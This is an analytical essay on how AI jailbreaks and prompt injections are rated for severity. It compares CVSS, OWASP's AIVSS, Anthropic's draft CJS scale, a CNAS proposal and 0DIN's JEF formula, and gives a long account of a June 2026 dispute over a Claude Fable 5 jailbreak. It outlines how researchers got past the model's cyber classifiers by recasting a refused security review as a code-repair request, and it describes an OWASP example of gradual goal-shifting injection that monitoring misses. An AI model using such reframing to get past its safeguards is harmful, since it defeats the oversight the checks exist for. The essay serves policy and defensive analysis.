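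Nobody can compare results across the tables. A company with one team for security flaws and another for harmful content has no common scale for deciding which problems need engineers first. Customers can't compare vendors either, because the categories and thresholds differ. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) as a vulnerability. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier version of its terms, accepted such reports if the prompt contained sensitive information. 0DIN, a separate bounty program for AI flaws, rates prompt injection from "Low to High", while Microsoft's scale for it reaches Critical.

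A shared formula doesn't guarantee comparable scores, so this objection is weaker than it may seem. EchoLeak, for example, has scores of both 7.5 and 9.3 under the same version of CVSS. The range of defensible scores is even wider for jailbreaks. Using separate tables loses little useful information in such cases.

The more serious problem is that the tables for harmful content often contain no ranking. Microsoft lists both nuclear-weapons information and profanity as areas of concern but assigns neither a severity. A separate scale could rank jailbreaks by capability gain instead of treating them as data leaks. Without one, people have to argue the severity of each jailbreak separately, as they did over a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

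## The June 2026 dispute over a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program, could use it. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

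Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared a report with administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down; Anthropic kept them online.

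The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script that tried Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

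Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work with officials. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a listed group of organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

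### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon appears not to have published its report. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organizations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave Moussouris a research paper and asked for an opinion. Anthropic said only that it believed this report was the basis for the government's order.

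Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic's description changed over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, mentioned a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris's article mentions only test scripts, but the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Moussouris as saying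 the scripts could become proof-of-concept code.

These descriptions may all refer to the same output, since a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. But a rater who reads "test script" will probably choose a lower severity than one who reads "exploit", much as the phrase "remote attackers" seems to have misled students in the experiment by Allodi and colleagues.

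### The competing assessments

Anthropic called the finding a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, meaning it unblocked a specific behavior rather than a wide range. Moussouris said it wasn't a bypass at all, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

The administration considered the jailbreak serious. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made its case in a social media post, which Tom's Hardware described in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails between the consumer model and the cyber abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. He also said that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had refused to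 fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to the company who denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

One disagreement was over whether help with defensive work can count as harm. Anthropic took a middle position, calling the behavior a borderline case that its classifiers should have blocked, but only as a precaution. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of how harmful it considers different requests. It lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon test involved all three. Raters could therefore call the test benign if they judge the request, or high-risk if they judge the exploit code.

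Moussouris also warned that any attempt to block the behavior would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique, but programmers now get more refusals during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports the warning.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got.

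Security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, which had about 100 signatures when Fortune (2026) reported on it. They wrote that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also questioned whether the reported results counted as offensive capabilities.

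An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing what the models might produce if their safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic was comparing what they had produced in one test. If Fable 5 and a much weaker model both find an easy flaw, that is little evidence of whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find a hard one.

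The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this objection in *The Once and Future Fable 3* by imagining a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, which would be alarming even though the bear hurt nobody. Mowshowitz thinks nothing escaped in this case, but proposes an experiment that could prove otherwise. Testers would try to exploit real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would use the technique on Fable 5 and others would use the two weaker models. The experiment would show a capability gain only if the testers using Fable 5 did better.

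Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. But the tests it describes in its June 30 post cover only the flaws Amazon reported, so they don't show whether the technique could expose such abilities in other cases.

The parties also disagreed about how broadly the technique worked. It might be "narrow" in the kinds of task it unblocks but still work on many targets, because anyone can ask a model to repair any piece of code. Results on known and planted flaws are weak evidence of how well it would work on code whose flaws nobody has found. Anthropic pointed out that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. That is evidence about the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't establish how broadly a technique found later would work.

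### The evidence behind the order

On June 12, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. But officials also had a report from Amazon, and Anthropic itself had reviewed a report and a demonstration. The complaint is therefore stronger as an objection to how officials treated Anthropic than as proof that they had no written evidence.

It is unclear how much the government checked before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency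 review and did not need one.

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) leaves open whether the tests came before the order. Less than a day passed between Amazon's Thursday night call and the letter, so any tests in that time must have been brief.

CAISI appears not to have published its findings, so the available accounts are second-hand. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Axios' source says CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards that stop most attacks can still miss one. Neither includes CAISI's view of how severe the jailbreak was.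 Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the judgement that the safeguards were strong to CAISI.

Amazon has said little more. During the dispute, a spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. On the eve of Fable 5's return to Amazon's cloud service, Amazon's security chief, Amy Herzog, published the AWS post *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Herzog wrote that Amazon had helped improve the guardrails and that the new version did not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". The post contains no rating of the original jailbreak.

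### What a CVSS vector could have recorded

Nobody involved appears to have published a CVSS vector for the jailbreak. Anthropic and the administration could have agreed on much of it, since the attack works over a network and requires no action from a victim. The impact metrics would have been harder to agree on. As with the chatbot that writes instructions for a crime, the CVSS 3.1 score could be 0.0, 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how the rater interprets Integrity.

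| Disputed question | Where CVSS could record the answer |
|---|---|
| Do defensive requests count as harm? | Only indirectly, in the impact metrics |
| What could other tools already do? | Nowhere |
| How broadly does the technique work? | Nowhere |
| How good is the evidence? | In an optional version 3.1 metric, Report Confidence |

The Scope metric doesn't measure breadth, despite its name, so a jailbreak that unblocks a single task could have the same vector as one that unblocks every cyberattack ability.

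Report Confidence multiplies the score by 1 if someone has confirmed the flaw, 0.96 if the evidence is reasonable but incomplete, and 0.92 if the details are unknown or disputed. The lowest value would reduce a 7.5 to 6.9, from High to Medium. Doubts about the evidence could therefore have changed the severity band, but proof that a much weaker model could do the same thing would not have affected the score. Version 4.0 dropped this metric.

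The known flaws in the open-source code had their own CVE records. Any scores in those records describe the danger of running the unpatched software, not how much Fable 5 adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic's draft CJS scale, published in July, rates that increase directly.

### How independent the raters were

The analysts surveyed scored the same written descriptions separately and had little reason to prefer one score over another. The people who judged the Fable 5 jailbreak saw different evidence from one another, and most had a stake in the result.

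Anthropic wanted its product back online. The administration had to justify an order that had no precedent for an AI model. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, though Sacks denied that the two were connected. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, and sells access to its models, but it also has to protect its own cloud customers from attack.

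Moussouris comes closest to being an independent rater. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her and supplied the paper, and she had previously campaigned to exempt defensive security work from export controls. None of this makes her description of the tests wrong, and it is specific enough for Amazon or the government to dispute.

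The open letter supports Moussouris's interpretation less than the number of signatures suggests. She wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the paper. They could use their own work to judge what other models do, but they could not independently assess the reported jailbreak.

The same caution applies to the other companies' calls to officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If so, the companies may have been reacting to the same finding, not confirming it separately.

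Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials issued the order partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion played a part, the strength of the response is a poor guide to how severe officials thought the jailbreak was.

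This incident shows that informed people can describe the same finding as either normal defensive work or a national security threat, but one case can't show how often this happens, or how much of the disagreement came from unclear definitions rather than different evidence or interests. The withdrawal of the controls doesn't settle who was right either. Lutnick's statement withdrawing them, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then, so officials could lift the order without changing their minds about the original danger.

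### A standing process and the case for acting early

Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued on June 26 that the government needs a permanent process for such cases. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Hayum proposes that CAISI and the NSA collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity on four axes Hayum suggests and share the results across the government. Depending on the assessment, the response could be a patch, identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, a shutdown. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers were likely to target.

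Two of these steps address gaps in the Fable 5 evidence. Testing other models would show whether the jailbreak added anything to existing tools, and testing variants would show how broadly it worked. The process would not settle whether a request to repair code counts as harmful, because that depends on a definition officials would have to choose in advance.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments would help with the first step, but they come from one company and don't oblige the government to assess anything before acting.

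The main argument against waiting for an assessment is that the harm could occur in the meantime. Suppose officials estimate that a jailbreak has probability p of unlocking severe attacks, that those attacks would do harm H before testing is finished, and that a shutdown would cost C. Shutting the model down before the assessment makes sense if p × H is greater than C, even when p is small. Mowshowitz rejects the government's reading of the jailbreak but accepts a version of this argument. He thinks the White House should get some deference when it declares an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards.

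This reasoning supports a brief shutdown better than a long one. A shutdown does more harm each day that defenders and other customers go without the model, while testing should make p less uncertain. Anthropic had already compared the reported results with GPT-5.5 by the evening of June 12, so testers can do at least one useful check within hours. An experiment on unpatched software would take longer, and a temporary suspension with a fixed end date could give them time to run it.

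## Scoring rules written for AI systems

A CVSS vector cannot record how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, or how much an AI agent can do once someone has manipulated it. Two newer scoring systems try to fill these gaps. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score based on what the affected agent can do. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) does not use CVSS and instead rates what a jailbreak gives an attacker. AIVSS reached version 0.8 in March 2026, and CJS appeared as a draft in July. Neither appears to have been revised since.

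### The AIVSS equation

OWASP treats an agent's abilities as a multiplier on the severity of ordinary flaws. In its example, a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The rater must start with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten "amplification factors".

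| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, high-authority tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
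| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs |
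| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The calculation has three steps:

- Factor sum = the ten ratings added together
- Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

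The AARS is a share of the distance between the base score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective defenses, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The threat multiplier is set to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.00 unless a rater has reason to change them. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

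OWASP changed the quantitative model in AIVSS between versions 0.5 and 0.8, after receiving more than 1,000 public comments. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so an AIVSS score means little unless the rater gives the version.

### A prompt injection, step by step

One of OWASP's ten worked examples is a prompt injection in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results, and the monitoring system raises no alarm. The attack's CVSS base score is 2.1 (Low). The assistant gets 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three factors, for a factor sum of 6.5.

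The AARS is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding the base score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High). The agent's features contribute more than twice as much to the score as the flaw does.

A rater could easily disagree with one of those ten ratings, the 1 for language. A 1 means that natural language drives planning and tool use, yet the example gives the assistant 0 for tools. An assistant that only answers questions seems closer to 0.5 for language. Changing that rating to 0.5 makes the factor sum 6.0, the AARS 4.60 and the final score 6.7 (Medium).

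A half-point change in any factor changes the final score by 0.05 × (10 − CVSS base) × the threat multiplier, before mitigation. That is 0.38 points in this example, but only 0.03 for a flaw with a base score of 9.4. Disagreements about how to rate the agent therefore matter most for flaws with low CVSS base scores, which include many jailbreaks and prompt injections that only change what a model writes.

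The base score in the example is also wrong. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker must engage in a dialogue, but this CVSS metric covers only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting the value to None raises the base score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6.

### Closer scores, fewer distinctions

In that correction, a difference of 4.2 points in CVSS became a difference of 1.5 in AIVSS. The equation always narrows differences in this way. If two raters agree about the agent but not about the base score, the gap between their final scores is the original gap multiplied by [1 − (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier]. With a public exploit, 37% of the gap remains at a factor sum of 6.5, and 8% remains at 9.5.

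Raters who use AIVSS on capable agents should therefore give scores closer to each other's than raters who use CVSS alone. But the equation shrinks real differences between flaws by the same proportion, so the scores also make it harder to tell more severe flaws from less severe ones.

In OWASP's own ten examples, the AIVSS adjustment mostly raises the scores. The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with one Low, three Medium, three High and three Critical. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with three High and seven Critical. OWASP warns that the adjustment can substantially reorder findings, but in these examples it reverses the order of only one pair, whose base scores of 7.4 and 7.1 become 9.3 and 9.4.

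The examples illustrate serious risks in powerful systems, so they are not a fair sample of all agents. AIVSS does score the same flaw higher in a capable agent than in a limited one. A flaw with a base score of 5.3 and a public exploit would get 6.2 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 and 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 9. This helps a company decide which of its agents to restrict, but it is less useful for deciding which of several flaws in the same agent to fix first.

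Some factors may also do little to distinguish one agent from another. Opacity is 1 in all ten examples and autonomy is 1 in nine. If most agents built on language models get the same ratings for these factors, their scores will all rise without making the agents easier to compare.

OWASP's scoring can count an agent's reach twice. OWASP tells raters to judge the CVSS impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links with other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent interactions then raise the score again for much the same reason.

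The AIVSS equation has no equivalent of the CVSS rule that a flaw with no impact scores 0. In an agent with a factor sum of 7, a jailbreak with a base score of 0 gets a final score of 6.8, just below High. That score may suit a dangerous jailbreak better than 0 would, but a harmless one gets the same score because the entire score comes from the agent.

### The agent or the attack

It's unclear whether the ten factors describe the agent or its role in a particular attack. OWASP defines 0 to mean that the agent lacks the characteristic, but several examples give 0 because the characteristic is irrelevant to the scenario.

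In one example, a coding error causes several agents to keep incomplete logs. The example gives 0 for language because the fault is in the code, and 0 for context because the fault doesn't depend on context. The final score is 8.3 (High). A rater who scored the agents themselves might well give 1 for both, since most such agents take instructions in natural language and respond to their surroundings. That would raise the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the final score to 9.2 (Critical). In another example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and most of the factor ratings describe the attacker's agent.

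The mitigation factor can cause larger disagreements. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems. The attack scores 9.9 (Critical) with no effective mitigation, 8.2 (High) with partial mitigation, and 6.6 (Medium) with strong mitigation. No flaw can score above 8.3 with partial mitigation or 6.7 with strong mitigation, so a rater who chooses either one cannot rate a flaw Critical, however severe it is otherwise.

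"Partial" covers defenses that are incomplete, unreliable or untested, while the category below it covers defenses that are absent or ineffective. A filter that catches some prompt injections but that nobody has tested against a determined attacker could fit either. The default of no mitigation helps here because anyone who wants a lower score has to provide evidence for it.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the final score can fall below it because the mitigation factor multiplies the base score as well as the increase. With strong mitigation, which has a factor of 0.67, the tool misuse example scores 6.6, compared with its CVSS score of 9.4. OWASP says the designers chose 0.67 by consensus and that it is provisional until organizations report how well their defenses work.

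### The warning about arithmetic

OWASP warns users that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells them not to average scores across findings, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. It still considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a band boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2.

This advice is sensible for the output, but the ten factor ratings are ordinal too, and the equation adds them, much as the OWASP Risk Rating averages its factors. Moving from no memory to memory within a session therefore raises the sum by as much as moving from tightly limited tools to broad control of cloud systems.

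The advice about bands also makes small differences matter a lot. Changing one factor by half a point in the prompt injection example moves the score by about as much as the gap between 6.8 and 7.2. And if a team ignores differences within a band, the seven Critical examples all rank equally. OWASP is working on SSVC decision trees to accompany the scores, which could help a team choose between those examples based on its own circumstances.

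OWASP presents a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors as an external check on the system. The contributors ranked the ten types of risk by severity and on average put access control violations first. Manipulation of an agent's goals was in their top three, although the worked example for it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. The two results are compatible because the example covers one mild case, while the contributors ranked the whole category.

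The average ranks covered only 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are tightly linked. Disagreement among respondents could also produce this result, because averaging very different rankings gives values near the middle. The survey also didn't ask two people to apply the equation to the same flaw, so it didn't measure how closely their scores would match.

### The four CJS axes

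Anthropic designed CJS only for jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | A technique that works very widely |
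| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

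*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

CJS is closer to a risk rating than to a CVSS-style severity score, because ease of weaponization and discoverability concern how soon an attack might happen. But none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. When Anthropic outlined the scheme in June, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Reviewers would have to account for active use by raising the level themselves.

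Anthropic considers expertise in hacking under capability gain and expertise in prompting language models under ease of weaponization, because raters might otherwise confuse the two. A technique that only a skilled prompter can use could still give that person the abilities of a far better hacker. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If the model reports fifty possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs that expertise.

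Capability gain should be easier to settle with evidence than the CVSS question of whether a jailbreak harms "integrity", because raters can give the same task to other models and tools and see whether those succeed. But a rater who works only from a written report, without running that comparison, will have to guess, as the analysts in Wunder and colleagues' study did with the CVSS impact metrics.

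### How the CJS total behaves

Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. Suppose the other three axes do too, and consider two hypothetical jailbreaks.

The secret jailbreak works on one developer's most capable model. A researcher spent months finding it and has told only the developer. With skilled prompting and many retries, it gets the model to find a critical, previously unknown flaw in one widely used program. No other tool can find this flaw. The jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5.

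The public jailbreak is a prompt that anyone can copy. It works on every major model and for many kinds of attack, but its output is only slightly better than what existing tools provide. It scores 1 for capability gain and 4 for each of the other three criteria, a total of 13.

Wherever the boundaries between levels are, the secret jailbreak can't get a higher provisional level than the public one. A dangerous technique can therefore start with a low rating because it is narrow and secret. Anthropic lets a reviewer correct for this by raising the level when a single output is severe enough to require a response, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely deployed software. A reviewer may also raise the level if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another one.

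The override would probably improve the rating of the secret jailbreak, but it would also make ratings depend on personal judgement in the cases where the stakes are highest. Two reviewers could agree on all four axes and still choose different levels, because the draft doesn't specify how far a given reason should raise the level.

The public jailbreak's rating depends heavily on whether its capability gain is scored 0 or 1. If a rater decides that "slightly better" is no real gain, the jailbreak drops from a total of 13 to CJS-0. The Fable 5 dispute was partly about this judgement, since the gain was probably zero for the flaws that Amazon reported but could have been much higher on harder targets.

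### Exponential levels and a plain sum

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Adding scores can make sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. The stop at zero also fits this interpretation, because if harm is a product and the capability gain is zero, the harm is zero no matter how easily the technique spreads.

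But the sum works this way only if one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak worse by the same multiple. Suppose each level covers four points of the total and is five times as serious as the level below. Each point then multiplies seriousness by about 1.5. All else equal, a jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability (4 for capability gain) would count as only 3.3 times as serious as one with the smallest gain above zero. The real ratio could easily be in the hundreds.

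Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", conceding that the levels are not a measurement. It also calls the scheme an early draft and has asked for criticism. One way to fix the problem would be to weight capability gain more heavily. Another would be to multiply a score for the harm by a score for how soon the harm could occur, so that a high value for one couldn't make up for a very low value for the other.

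### Judgement that can only raise a rating

The CJS rule against lowering a level biases ratings upward. If the sum gave the right level for 60 jailbreaks, and reviewers would mistakenly raise ten of them and lower ten others, the rule would block only the lowering, leaving ten jailbreaks rated too high and none too low. Reviewers also can't correct the sum when it overstates the danger, as it may for the public jailbreak.

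The draft gives reasons for raising a level but none for forbidding reductions. Its main protection against exaggerated ratings is that scoring stops when a jailbreak adds no capability beyond existing tools. This rule doesn't prevent exaggerated ratings for jailbreaks that add a little.

There is still a good case for the rule. A company that rates jailbreaks of its own product has a commercial reason to understate their severity. A fixed floor prevents it from lowering the rating after the axes have been scored, though not from choosing low axis scores in the first place. Missing a critical jailbreak may also do more harm than overreacting to a minor one, although the loss of Fable 5 for more than two weeks showed that overreaction does harm too.

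### The CNAS axes and 0DIN's formula

CNAS's June proposal for government assessments has four axes, which partly match those of CJS. One axis, universality, measures whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field or across several fields. Another, unlocks, measures how dangerous the released content is, and content that is already available ranks lowest. A third, diffusion, measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

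Depth, which has no direct counterpart in CJS, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. The distinction matters because an agent can take many steps toward an attack on its own. However, a depth rating may quickly become outdated. CNAS, citing Anthropic's Fable 5 model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to agentic work within days.

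CNAS assigns no numbers and doesn't combine the axes, so raters can't make arithmetic mistakes and readers can see when a jailbreak is narrow but grave. But an official can't tell from the ratings which of two jailbreaks is worse unless one is worse on every axis.

Mozilla's bug bounty program 0DIN takes the opposite approach and calculates nearly everything. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

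JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

JEF stands for Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, R is the share of test subjects it works on, and F is fidelity, the quality of the forbidden output. 0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%.

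*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes separate modules that score, from 0 to 100, how much prohibited content a model produces. The subjects include illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations.

JEF is probably the easiest of these schemes to repeat. Two people who run the same tests should get nearly the same score, apart from random variation in the models' answers. Its validity is more doubtful. The formula has no term for how harmful a subject is, so a jailbreak that reproduces copyrighted text could score the same as one that gives detailed help with a chemical weapon. The score also depends on the choice of vendors, models and subjects, which 0DIN says may change over time.

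### Two jailbreaks under four schemes

The table shows each scheme's scores for the secret and public jailbreaks. The AIVSS scores assume that both jailbreaks affect the same agent, which has a factor sum of 7 and no effective mitigation. They also assume that a strict rater gives both a CVSS base score of 0 and that nobody has yet used either in an attack. The JEF scores assume that 0DIN has suitable tests for cyberattacks and that both jailbreaks have 80% fidelity. The secret jailbreak works on one of five vendors, one of ten models and one of three subjects, and the public one works on all of them.

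| Scheme | Secret jailbreak | Public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| CJS total before any override | 5 | 13, or CJS-0 if the rater sees no real gain |
| CNAS | Low universality and diffusion, severe unlocks | High universality and diffusion, minor unlocks |
| JEF | 4.05 | 9.4 |

AIVSS doesn't distinguish between the two attacks. JEF scores the public jailbreak much higher because it works in more places. CJS can rank either attack higher, depending on a one-point difference in the capability gain score and on whether a reviewer uses the override. CNAS records the trade-off and leaves the decision to officials.

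The schemes also differ on attacks that work only some of the time, which would lower a CJS score but raise an AIVSS score. In Anthropic's June outline of CJS, a technique that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponization. Under AIVSS, an agent whose behavior varies a lot scores higher for non-determinism. The CJS rule makes sense from the point of view of an attacker, who finds unpredictability inconvenient. The AIVSS rule makes sense for the company that runs the agent, which can't rule out a failure just because several tests went well.

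All these differences come from the rules themselves, not from disagreement between raters. Neither OWASP nor Anthropic reports a test in which several people independently score the same cases, so it is unknown how much raters would disagree under AIVSS or CJS. The worked examples don't show this either, because each contains only one set of answers.

### Who should maintain the scales

Anthropic is drafting CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, just as they would doubt a vulnerability scoring system run by software vendors. It would prefer that the work move to OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, which include a wider range of organizations.

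Resilient Cyber calls AIVSS the most natural home for CJS, but its author also has a stake in this and discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Moving CJS there wouldn't exclude developers, but they would share control with banks, universities and government agencies. According to OWASP, the founding members of AIVSS include employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer sits on its review board.

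Developers have knowledge that a severity scale needs, such as what their safeguards should block and how a jailbroken model compares with unreleased ones. But when a developer writes the scale, one company can decide which requests its classifiers should stop, what counts as an existing tool and how serious a bypass is. Anthropic uses almost the same test to decide what to block and how serious a bypass is. It wants Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it gives a jailbreak a high capability gain when the output goes well beyond what such models can do. If Anthropic misjudged those models, it would weaken both the safeguard and the rating of its failure.

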